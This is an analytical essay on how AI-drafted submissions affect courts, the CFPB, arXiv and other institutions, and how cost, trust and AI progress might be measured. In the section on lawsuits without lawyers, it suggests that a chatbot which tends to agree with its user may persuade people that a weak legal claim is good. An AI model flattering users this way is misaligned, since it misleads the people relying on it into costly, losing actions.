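Even the three-star figure shows only who writes the spam, not whether the amount has increased. If spammers had replaced human-written messages with AI-written ones one for one, recipients would have no extra load. For the same reason, an institution's figures need two grades, one for the count and one for the explanation of any change. A court's count of lawsuits is highly reliable, but its explanation for an increase may be a guess.

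### Lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts have some of the best records for separating the two, because they publish data on individual cases going back decades. Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. They focused on people who represent themselves, because AI reduces the cost of drafting a lawsuit most for them.

| | Before AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
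| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Share of all cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Docket entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

The annual figures are for the 2025 fiscal year. Docket entries are the filings, orders and hearings that a court records. The counts here cover the first 180 days of cases filed in the second quarter of 2025. Entries from self-represented cases rose by 158% per court. Since each case had 38% more entries, there must have been about 1.9 times as many cases (2.58 / 1.38). The increase in cases added more to the load than the increase in entries per case.

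Yet the courts resolve about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic. This is surprising, because only Congress can add judgeships and current guidance prohibits federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. The courts may have had spare capacity, or the new cases may need less work per entry. Judges and their staff may also be giving each filing less attention, which would mean a lower standard of checking. The data on volume and duration cannot rule this out.

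Outcomes have hardly changed either. Judges dismissed about 60% of the quickly resolved cases before AI and 63% afterwards, and self-represented litigants won less than 1% in both periods. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Among complaints written since ChatGPT's release, judges dismissed 61.1% of those that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. The first group cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4, but those cases were more likely to end before the defendant answered.

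The two results are compatible. If about one complaint in seven looks AI-written, and judges dismiss those complaints 7.5 percentage points more often than the rest, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one percentage point. A court could therefore receive many weak AI-written complaints without a visible change in its overall dismissal rate.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons why the polished complaints do worse. A chatbot can supply citations more easily than the specific facts that a federal complaint needs. Easier drafting may bring in weaker cases, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may persuade them that a poor claim is good. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. But the AI-looking complaints don't come mainly from habitual litigants, since 79% were filed by people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others.

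### Estimating AI's share of an increase

One way to estimate AI's share is to project the old trend forward and see how far the new figures depart from it. Cohen-Sasson does this with an interrupted time series:

share = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Here t is the quarter, T is the quarter of ChatGPT's release, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in slope. There was no clear jump, but from T on the share of self-represented plaintiffs grew by an extra 0.73 percentage points each quarter. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the share was about eight percentage points above the old trend.

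A technology that spreads over several years would be expected to produce a gradual rise. But the equation also includes in d the effects of everything else that changed after 2022. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* names two other possible causes of the rise. Households were falling further behind on their debts, and in 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves. According to its interpretation of Shah and Levy's data, the self-represented share had already risen from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, before chatbots could have contributed.

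Another objection in the critique is that filings started to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. This point is weaker because courts were recovering from the pandemic and filings with lawyers rose too. The self-represented share was 11.6% in fiscal year 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, then jumped to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. That timing fits AI better than household debt, which had been growing for longer. The change in federal enforcement could still explain part of the 2025 jump.

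Another approach is to look for AI-generated text in the complaints themselves. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 random complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The 800 older complaints test how often the detector raises false alarms on legal documents, which partly answers Georgetown Law's objection that nobody had tested it on such documents. They are weaker evidence about false alarms for self-represented people who write English as a second language, because the archive contains mostly lawyers' filings. Detectors also miss AI text that people have reworked, so the true share could be well above 18%.

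Cohen-Sasson's measure is simpler and easier to inspect. It combines how much sentence length varies, how often words typical of AI appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. Since some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share of older complaints that score just as high. After this correction, 13.9% of freely written complaints since ChatGPT's release are probably AI-drafted. For complaints on standard court forms, where there is less prose to generate, the figure is 4.3%.

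The share of complaints that AI helped to write differs from the share that AI caused. For every 100 self-represented cases that plaintiffs filed before ChatGPT, they now file about 155. If 13.9% of the 155 are AI-drafted, that is about 22 cases. Even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without AI, they would account for only 40% of the 55 extra cases. Some of them surely would have sued anyway, which lowers the figure. Other plaintiffs used AI only for advice or encouragement and wrote the complaint themselves, which raises it. The 13.9% comes from just two categories of case, so the calculation is only a rough check on claims that AI explains the whole increase.

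A third method compares services that differ in how much AI can help. Suppose free-text appeals rise from 1,000 to 1,800 a month, while appeals on a tick-box form rise from 1,000 to 1,200. If both would have grown equally without AI, and AI had no effect on the number of tick-box appeals, then AI caused about 600 of the 800 extra free-text appeals. If AI also prompted some people to fill in the tick-box form, the true number is higher.

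Shah and Levy compare types of lawsuit in this way. They call a type "simple" if many people represented themselves in it before AI, as in civil rights and foreclosure cases, and "complex" if few did, as in patent cases. The self-represented share rose sharply in simple cases and barely changed in complex ones. Docket entries per case rose 48% in simple cases and about 1% in complex ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Georgetown Law points out, patent holders and investors are much richer than people facing foreclosure. Economic hardship would also have increased the number of simple cases but not complex ones. A better comparison would be between similar people who differ only in the form they have to submit. Better still, an agency could offer AI help to a random sample of eligible people and measure how much more often they apply than the rest. Schmitz and colleagues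 also suggest using surveys and data from AI companies. One study they cite classified about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini as seeking help with government.

### A surge in complaints with several causes

The CFPB's complaint counts show how volume can mislead without such a comparison. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026), the agency received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, almost 3.2 million in 2024 and more than 6.6 million in 2025. A reader who saw only those totals would suspect that AI caused the increase.

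But 88% of the complaints in 2025 were about credit reports, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). A chatbot can write a complaint about a bank charge just as easily, so there must be a cause specific to credit reports. In its annual report, the CFPB (2026) blames "credit repair and other actors" for misusing the system. Credit repair companies charge people for disputing unfavourable entries in their credit records, so they have a reason to file in bulk.

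AI may still have helped them. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes a CFPB report that discusses complaints drafted with ChatGPT. Credit reporting agencies use software that rejects batches of complaints containing the same phrases, and a chatbot can get around this by wording each complaint differently. The CFPB treats this as one of several factors and doesn't say how much it contributed.

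Researchers could learn more from the complaints themselves. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) analyses 687,241 of them, from January 2022 to August 2024. The series starts before ChatGPT's release, when almost nobody could have used an AI tool to write a complaint. Extending it through 2025 and separating credit reports from other products would show whether AI-written text grew fastest for the products where complaints grew fastest.

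The number of complaints quadrupled in two years, but companies still gave timely answers to more than 99% of those the CFPB forwarded to them. The agency forwards most complaints to the companies concerned, so most of the work of answering fell on them, and their costs don't appear in the agency's figures.

### How institutions have responded

Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects so far to be moderate. They found overworked staff and requests for more money, but no service that had collapsed. The more serious cases involve tax valuations, social courts and civil claims. These cases share two features. Each successful submission is worth a lot to the sender or legally obliges the office to act, and difficult paperwork used to be the main limit on demand. An agency can check its services for both features now, without forecasting what AI will be able to do.

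Governments explicitly responded to flooding in 56% of the cases, usually with small measures. In 25% of the cases they introduced AI tools, for example to sort public comments or detect fake medical certificates. In 17% they added friction, which makes submitting harder, and in 15% they redesigned part of the service. The redesigns were minor. One, for example, was a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is real. Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to stop most floods because it stopped earlier ones, but they didn't measure whether any of these responses worked.

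At the end of January 2026, curl instead stopped paying for reports of security flaws, so careless reports could no longer earn money. The drawback is that careful researchers also go unpaid.

arXiv, the largest server for preprints, chose friction. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its figures: 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. arXiv relies on volunteers to screen papers, and a small group of authors was taking up much of their time, according to its editorial adviser Thomas Dietterich, whom Gault (2026) quotes. Other authors' papers could be delayed for days or weeks.

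arXiv had already tried narrower rules. It stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, then required new authors to have an endorsement from an established one. It also threatened a year's suspension for anyone who submits unchecked AI output. The suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", as CERN Courier (2026) reports, such as references to papers that don't exist. An author who checks the references can still submit ten thin papers a month.

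On 1 October arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time, a measure it calls a stopgap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) notes, but this doesn't show that the cap failed. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, whereas doubling in two years requires almost 3% a month. The cap may have slowed the growth, or October may just have been a slower month than usual. We need several more months of data to tell.

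### Fees and fair access

Fees are among the quickest kinds of friction to introduce where a payment system exists. Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests because of a large number of AI-generated ones. But a £60 fee is a serious obstacle to someone applying for help with the rent, and trivial to a company that files claims for profit. Charging for welfare applications is also illegal in many places. Fees, like limits on the number of requests, don't limit how long each request is.

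Refunding the £60 fee to everyone who succeeds would make it fairer. Someone with an 80% chance of success would then lose £12 on average, and someone with a 10% chance would lose £54. That would deter weak claims far more than strong ones, but applicants would still have to pay the £60 in advance.

A limit on requests per person applies equally to rich and poor people. To enforce it, an agency has to know who is applying, which is why Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting the most exposed services to digital identity systems. The CFPB's recent changes, which go partly in this direction, include stronger identity protections and a standard process for credit reporting complaints, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Larger redesigns need money, cooperation between agencies and often new laws, so an agency that waits for a surge will probably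 have only fees and limits available.

Self-represented filings in American federal courts rose even though it costs $405 to file a civil case. Courts waive advance payment for people who can't afford the fee, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with such a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. Multiplying those shares by Cohen-Sasson's average quarterly counts gives an estimated rise of about 31% in filings with a waiver and about 72% in filings without one. Most of the growth therefore came from people who could pay $405. A fee high enough to deter them would be hardest on those who earn slightly too much for a waiver.

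## Comparing the cost of outputs with trust in institutions

Caps, fees and identity checks help an institution keep up with its work, but people outside it care about whether they can still rely on what it accepts. AI lowers the cost of producing papers, claims and lawsuits, and no established index compares that falling cost with trust in the institutions that judge them. "Cost relative to trust" could mean at least two things, and the two measures worked out here are reconstructions, not published statistics.

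### What acceptance costs and what it is worth

One measure treats trust as other people's readiness to rely on what an institution has accepted. It divides the cost of getting an output accepted by the value of that acceptance to others:

acceptance ratio = (g / a) / (n × (v − e · L))

Here g is the cost of generating one submission and a is the share of submissions that the institution accepts, so an accepted output costs g / a on average. If n people or groups rely on that output, acceptance saves each of them v, the cost of checking it themselves. But a share e of accepted outputs is wrong, and relying on a wrong one causes a loss of L.

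The numbers below, for a peer-reviewed paper, are invented.

| Input | Before AI | After AI | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one submission (g) | $10,000 | $1,000 | Authors, from time records and AI bills |
| Share accepted (a) | 25% | 10% | The journal |
| Groups that rely on the paper (n) | 20 | 20 | Anyone, roughly, from citations |
| Checking saved per group (v) | $1,500 | $1,500 | The groups, if they log their time |
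| Accepted papers that are wrong (e) | 4% | 12% | Nobody, unless someone re-examines a sample |
| Loss from relying on a wrong paper (L) | $10,000 | $10,000 | Hardly anyone |

Before AI, an accepted paper costs $40,000 to produce. Each of the 20 groups saves $1,500 on checking but loses an average of $400 to errors, so acceptance is worth 20 × $1,100, or $22,000, and the ratio of cost to value is 1.8. After AI, an accepted paper costs $10,000 and acceptance is worth 20 × $300, or $6,000, so the ratio is 1.7. The ratio barely changes, even though acceptance loses almost three-quarters of its value.

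The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the journal had kept it at 4%, the ratio would have fallen to 0.45, a gain for science. At 15%, the expected loss would equal the checking saved, so acceptance would have no value to readers, and sensible ones would go back to checking every paper. Yet the error rate is one of the inputs that nobody routinely observes.

The ratio also leaves out the journal's own costs. If referees spend $600 worth of time on each submission, refereeing adds $2,400 to the cost of an accepted paper before AI and $6,000 afterwards, which is more than a third of the total.

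AI could also change how much checking a reader avoids by relying on the journal. Saunders points out that authors used to be the first referees of their own work, because anyone who had spent months on an argument knew where it was weak. In September 2026, nine senior mathematicians thought it necessary to state the norm that authors should understand a paper's argument and verify it themselves. If authors stop doing so, readers have more to check, and a journal that still checks properly becomes more valuable to them. Where nobody has the resources to check, Saunders expects readers to trust well-known names instead.

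For a court filing, the data are better on cost than on value. Courts publish their fees and outcomes, so an analyst can estimate how much a successful claim costs. Reversals give some idea of the error rate, but only for appealed cases. Reliance is also harder to interpret, because an employer ordered by a court to withhold wages has to comply even if they don't trust the court.

### Generation cost beside public confidence

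The other measure compares generation cost with the public's confidence in the institution. Data exist for both, but dividing one by the other gives a misleading number. By the main estimates, the price of a given benchmark score has been falling at least fivefold a year. At fivefold a year, it would fall 125-fold in three years. Average confidence in 14 American institutions rose from 26% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. Cost divided by confidence would therefore have fallen about 130-fold over that period. If confidence had instead halved to 13%, the ratio would still have fallen about 62-fold. The fall in cost dominates both results, so a reader couldn't tell from either whether the public had lost confidence in institutions.

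Cost and trust are hard to compare partly because they are measured in different units. A fall in price from $10 to $5 is the same proportional change as one from $2 to $1, but nobody knows whether a fall in confidence from 80% to 40% is as serious as one from 40% to 20%. Plotting cost and trust as separate lines on a chart would avoid this difficulty, but it wouldn't show that a change in one had caused a change in the other.

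### What pollsters ask

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, runs one of the largest trust surveys. It defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will behave as well as one expects. Respondents rate their trust in their national government from 0 to 10, and answers of 6 or more count as high or moderately high trust. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that, on average across 33 member countries, 40% of respondents had high or moderately high trust and 43% had low or no trust. In the 18 countries with data from every wave, the share answering 6 or more was 43.2% in 2021, fell to 40.8% in 2023 and then rose to 42.7%. ChatGPT came out between the first two waves, but the fall is weak evidence about AI because the pandemic had probably raised trust in 2021 and was followed by inflation.

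Gallup asks Americans whether they have "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" or "very little" confidence in an institution, and counts only the top two answers. Gallup (2026) found that 38% had confidence in higher education by this standard, down from 42% a year earlier. Another 37% said "some", and many of them might have chosen a 6 on the OECD's scale. The measured level of trust depends heavily on the question, so only changes in answers to the same question mean much. But if each poll reached about 1,000 people, a four-point change is close to what chance alone could produce.

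The United States didn't take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports how Americans answered the same question in spring 2026. Only 27% said they trusted the federal government, which would have put the country 31st out of 39. Gallup's average is also 27%, but this is a coincidence, since Gallup's list includes banks, churches and newspapers.

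An analyst looking for damage from agentic flooding should probably start with trust in the civil service and local government rather than trust in the national government. The OECD found that experience of everyday services matters much more for the first two, while trust in the national government depends mostly on how people think it handles complex decisions. The OECD's averages show no damage to services so far, since satisfaction with administrative services rose from 64% in 2021 to 67% in 2025, but national averages could easily miss a few overloaded offices.

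### When stated trust and reliance diverge

People's behaviour can move in the opposite direction to their survey answers, as a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung shows. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 17,199 readers one of two quizzes. Readers asked to pick out AI-generated pictures got only 28% of the answers right on average, while those asked in which countries some pictures had been taken got 88% right.

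The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered stated trust in every news source, including the newspaper, by about 0.05 standard deviations in the July 2026 results, though Campante and colleagues report a drop of 0.1 in their abstract. Either drop was tiny. Readers had rated their trust in the newspaper at about 2.9 out of 3, and the quiz lowered that rating by about 0.02.

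Yet those readers then used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% over the next three days relative to the other group, and after five months their subscription rate was 1.1 percentage points higher, which means about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes all sources less reliable, but harms careful ones less. For example, readers might think the newspaper is right 95% of the time and social media 80%, then lower these estimates to 93% and 60% after the quiz. They would trust the newspaper less, but its lead over social media would grow from 15 percentage points to 33.

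About 94% of the participants were subscribers, so the result may not apply to an institution that people already distrust. It also concerns a product that readers can cancel, whereas people can't opt out of dealing with a tax office. But it shows that a fall in surveyed trust needn't mean that people rely on an institution less.

Other behaviour can also measure trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) recorded whether 40 news readers checked an article's sources and whether they subscribed, along with their scores on a trust questionnaire. Subscriptions and scores fell when an article carried a detailed statement about its use of AI, but not when the statement was a single line. Counts of how often people recheck, including by asking for fresh proof of something already decided, measure trust only among those who can afford to check, because others may skip a check that is too expensive.

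### Trust and trustworthiness

An institution is trustworthy if its decisions are reliable, whatever people think of it. High trust in an institution that checks badly is dangerous. Suppose an agency certifies 1,000 products, one for each buyer, and a fifth of the certificates are wrong. If half the buyers rely on the certificate and the others test the product themselves, 100 people end up with a faulty product. If a publicity campaign persuades everyone to rely on the certificate, that number rises to 200, but a trust index would show an improvement.

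International polls show that a high confidence score proves little. According to Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026), median confidence in the national government was 62% in autocracies and 47% in liberal democracies. Some people in autocracies may be afraid to answer honestly. But confidence in the honesty of elections was only 47% in autocracies, compared with 64% in liberal democracies, which suggests that many people really do approve of governments whose elections they doubt.

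Greece shows the opposite mismatch. The OECD credits the country with stronger public finances, better anti-corruption rules and much faster processing of new pensions, but trust in the national government fell between 2023 and 2025. The OECD suggests that trust lags behind improvements, especially after a long crisis. Trust could be just as slow to fall when an institution gets worse. An office that started approving AI-written claims without properly checking them might keep the public's confidence for years, so it would need to re-examine some decisions and measure the error rate alongside any survey of trust.

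### What AI content and disclosure do to trust

People can lose trust in a message without losing trust in the institution behind it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. When people knew from the start that AI had written a message, they found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When they learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source substantially less. Without any disclosure, they didn't suspect AI, so an institution that hides its use of AI may keep its trust ratings in surveys until somebody finds out.

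AI pictures alone may have little effect on demand for news. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly differed between the two groups, possibly because participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

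AI can also help people discredit real evidence. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit of falsely calling a true story fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using real scandals and invented replies from the politicians involved. Calling a written report fake won politicians more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic mostly failed when the evidence was video, and it didn't generally reduce trust in the media.

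Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that the tactic can work against video too. They showed 182 people in Germany real footage of an American politician slurring their speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake, meaning a convincing AI fabrication. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

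This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the comparisons differ. Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared the false claim with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which admits the drunkenness. Only about 0.20 of the 1.22 points came through a stronger belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest may be due to the damage done by confessing. Trust in the media again showed no significant change, though a study of 182 people could easily fail to detect a small change.

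These experiments measure the effect of a single exposure. They can't rule out a slow decline in institutional trust after years of fakes and false denials, but they give little support to the idea that each piece of AI content reduces it by much.

### Does AI degrade institutions by design?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, are far more pessimistic, and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By institutions they mean the shared norms and habits of a field such as law, journalism or higher education, rather than particular courts or universities. They argue that these norms survive because people learn from experienced colleagues, argue over decisions and answer for the results, and that AI weakens all of this even when used as intended. Staff who hand tasks to AI lose skill, automated decisions remove people's chances to object, and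 people talk to chatbots instead of colleagues.

On this view, accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because people practise less when the AI is right and have to repair its mistakes when it is wrong. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of an insurer whose AI filter refuses a medical bill. The patient learns that care has become more expensive, but not whether the refusal was justified. Hartzog and Silbey also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who defied his instructions by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a system error. An AI in his post would have had no reason to disobey.

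The loss-of-practice argument resembles the "missing junior loop" in Catalini and colleagues' economic model, and neither has much direct evidence yet. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which 42% of people who received poor AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. That harm is real, but it comes from careless use of AI, while their thesis is about use that goes well. Their claim that AI can rarely produce original ideas is harder to defend now that AI models produce new mathematical results in large batches. The argument about accountability doesn't depend on that claim, and a very capable system that nobody can question may even make the accountability problem worse.

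In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work rather than as they actually work. Many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer, so their alternative to imperfect AI help is no help. If AI gets them a hearing, their trust in the courts could rise. American federal courts have received many more lawsuits from people without lawyers, but those plaintiffs still win less than 1% of quickly resolved cases. It is hard to say whether people who file and lose will think better of the courts than people who never filed.

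Better services might raise trust more directly. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that satisfaction with administrative services is associated with trust in the civil service being 5.4 percentage points higher. About 43% of respondents expected AI to help government tailor services to their needs, but only 35% expected it to treat people fairly, and another 35% expected none of the six benefits on the OECD's list. Faster decisions may therefore do little to raise trust if people think a machine made them unfairly.

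Institutions have also adapted to new technology before. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, notes that newspapers survived the move from typewriters and typesetting machines to computers. But he thinks this reply misses the best part of Hartzog and Silbey's paper, its attention to the norms that hold an institution together. He thinks those norms were weakening well before AI, and that AI may speed up their decline.

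The polls support the point about timing. Americans' confidence in institutions fell sharply in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, and Gallup links the declines to recessions, wars, scandals and political polarisation. Confidence was 27% in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, and 27% again in June 2026. Worldwide, median confidence in courts, banks and elections is higher than it was 20 years ago. These surveys don't show the decay that Hartzog and Silbey describe. Institutions could still be decaying from within, since confidence can lag behind performance, but testing for that would require evidence about skills and decisions inside them.

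### Why one ratio won't work

Even with compatible units, the surveys are too slow to track changes in AI prices. The OECD runs its survey every two years, and it published the autumn 2025 results in June 2026. If the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold to tenfold a year, it falls 25-fold to 100-fold between waves. With only three waves so far, the data could fit almost any explanation of how AI and trust are related.

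Cause and effect can also run in both directions. A flood of AI-written claims may create a backlog that reduces public confidence in an agency. But people who already distrust lawyers or officials may turn to a chatbot and send more claims, and a distrusted agency may lose the funding it needs to process them. In the OECD's data, people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust aren't necessarily more optimistic than others. Some people may simply be more trusting in general, so changing how a government uses AI would affect their answers less than the link suggests.

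A national average also combines institutions that have little in common. In Gallup's June 2026 poll, 67% of Americans had confidence in small business and 20% in large technology companies. Republicans' confidence in the presidency was 70 points higher than Democrats', so a change of president could move the average without any change in how well institutions check their work. And the polls leave out many of the bodies whose workload AI has most clearly increased. Gallup asks about the Supreme Court and the criminal justice system, but not about tax valuation offices, consumer complaints agencies or preprint servers.

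## Using several indicators together

Cost and trust don't fit into one ratio, but an analyst can still consider them together. Costa found no single number that could replace all the others and proposes a portfolio of 16 kinds of measure. They include the resources behind a model, its reliability and safety, users' preferences, effects on real work, and the accuracy of past forecasts.

### Gaps in the public record

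Costa originally wanted to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data couldn't support it, because only seven of the 62 systems in the August 2026 record have both a computing estimate and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight systems have a computing estimate, but none has a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon but only eight have a computing estimate, and all eight came out before 2026. Companies decide what to disclose, so a forecaster can't treat the missing figures as random.

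The record also contains less independent evidence than its 71 quantitative results suggest, because 52 of them (73%) come from METR's time horizon programme. Costa adds up the squares of each source's share of the results and gets 0.542. The reciprocal is 1.85, so the record is about as varied as one with two equally large sources. A flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52 results at once.

These percentages partly reflect how Costa, who worked alone, selected the systems and counted the results. METR's 52 results match two horizons, one at 50% success and one at 80%, for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa also classes 76% of the results as "laboratory releases", but that isn't the share AI companies produced by testing their own models. Only 17 results fall outside the class, so it must include most of METR's. The audit is good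 evidence that public data can't support a forecast based on computing power, but its percentages don't describe AI evaluation as a whole.

### Joining two versions of a test

Tests wear out, so a long trend usually has to combine results from an old version and a new one. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it measured 14 of its 33 models again. Two of them show why this matters:

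| | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on new suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Growth between the two | 34-fold | 89-fold |

An analyst who had only GPT-4's figure from the old suite and Opus 4.5's from the new one would calculate 38-fold growth and could not tell from those two numbers that the new suite alone gives 89-fold. The analyst would need results for models measured on both suites to see that the new one spreads weak and strong models further apart.

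Costa estimated the size of this effect from seven such models. Each doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. METR's old doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days. Dividing it by 1.21 gives about 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found directly. Seven models are too few for a precise conversion. Costa calculated that seven are enough to reliably detect a stretch of about 25%, but that detecting one of 10% would take about 31.

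The result can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentages, a one-point difference on MMLU corresponds to 1.31 points on MMLU-Pro. On a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the ratio is 0.98, so the differences between models are almost the same size on both tests.

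METR couldn't measure some old models again because they were no longer publicly available. Costa suggests running the same panel of open-weight models on every new version of a test, which would avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of those models. Public services also need an overlap when they change a measure. If a court changes its definition of a pending case, it should count cases under both definitions for a while. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether an increase comes from a growing backlog or the new definition.

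### Choosing the indicators

In April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggests tracking time horizons, scores on privately held benchmarks, and AI researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. They consider several imperfect signals more useful than one definitive metric. None of these signals covers the load on institutions, so a government preparing for agentic flooding would also have to track backlogs and error rates.

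Sarma and colleagues also want decision-makers to choose in advance the triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. People could already disagree about whether that has happened, so a usable trigger has to specify the test and the pass mark. In March, Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though both projects came with unusually precise specifications. But the best public models have a 50% horizon of 27 hours on METR's new tasks, or a little over three working days.

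Good tests also need people who can write them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that such people are scarce and express a question's usefulness for comparing leading models as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ and c are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't separate the models. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and rises as developers see the question or train for similar ones. Suppose the leading models all solve the same 80 of a test's 100 questions and all fail the same 15. Their ranking then depends on the other five. If developers have trained on three of those, only two still give reliable information.

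Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a useful question rises ever faster as models improve. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals, whose pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This shows that difficult work costs more, but not that the cost rises ever faster, and the tasks weren't necessarily benchmark questions. The data also come from micro1, a company that supplies this kind of labour and would benefit if buyers thought it scarce. Better support comes from METR, which found, according to Newsroom America, that none of the evaluations AI models designed for it were useful.

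If expert judgement is scarce, nobody can renew all 16 kinds of measure every few months. Prices and backlogs are easy to track because sellers and agencies already record them. Error rates take more work because somebody competent has to re-examine decisions, so experts' time may be better spent on measuring them than on another general benchmark.

### The case for a single number

Using several indicators together makes it easier for people to find support for what they already believe. If 16 unrelated indicators each have a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in a given year, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. A forecast that names one number and one date is much harder to reinterpret afterwards, and anyone can compare it with other forecasts.

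Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of capability forecasts in October. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecaster | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
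| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In November 2026, AI helped prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. Rising scores on mathematics tests were therefore a better guide to what AI would achieve in the field than the researchers' forecasts.

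These misses are not independent evidence, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have made all of them. Other forecasts were too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Some shorter-term forecasts were close. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. However, forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 points.

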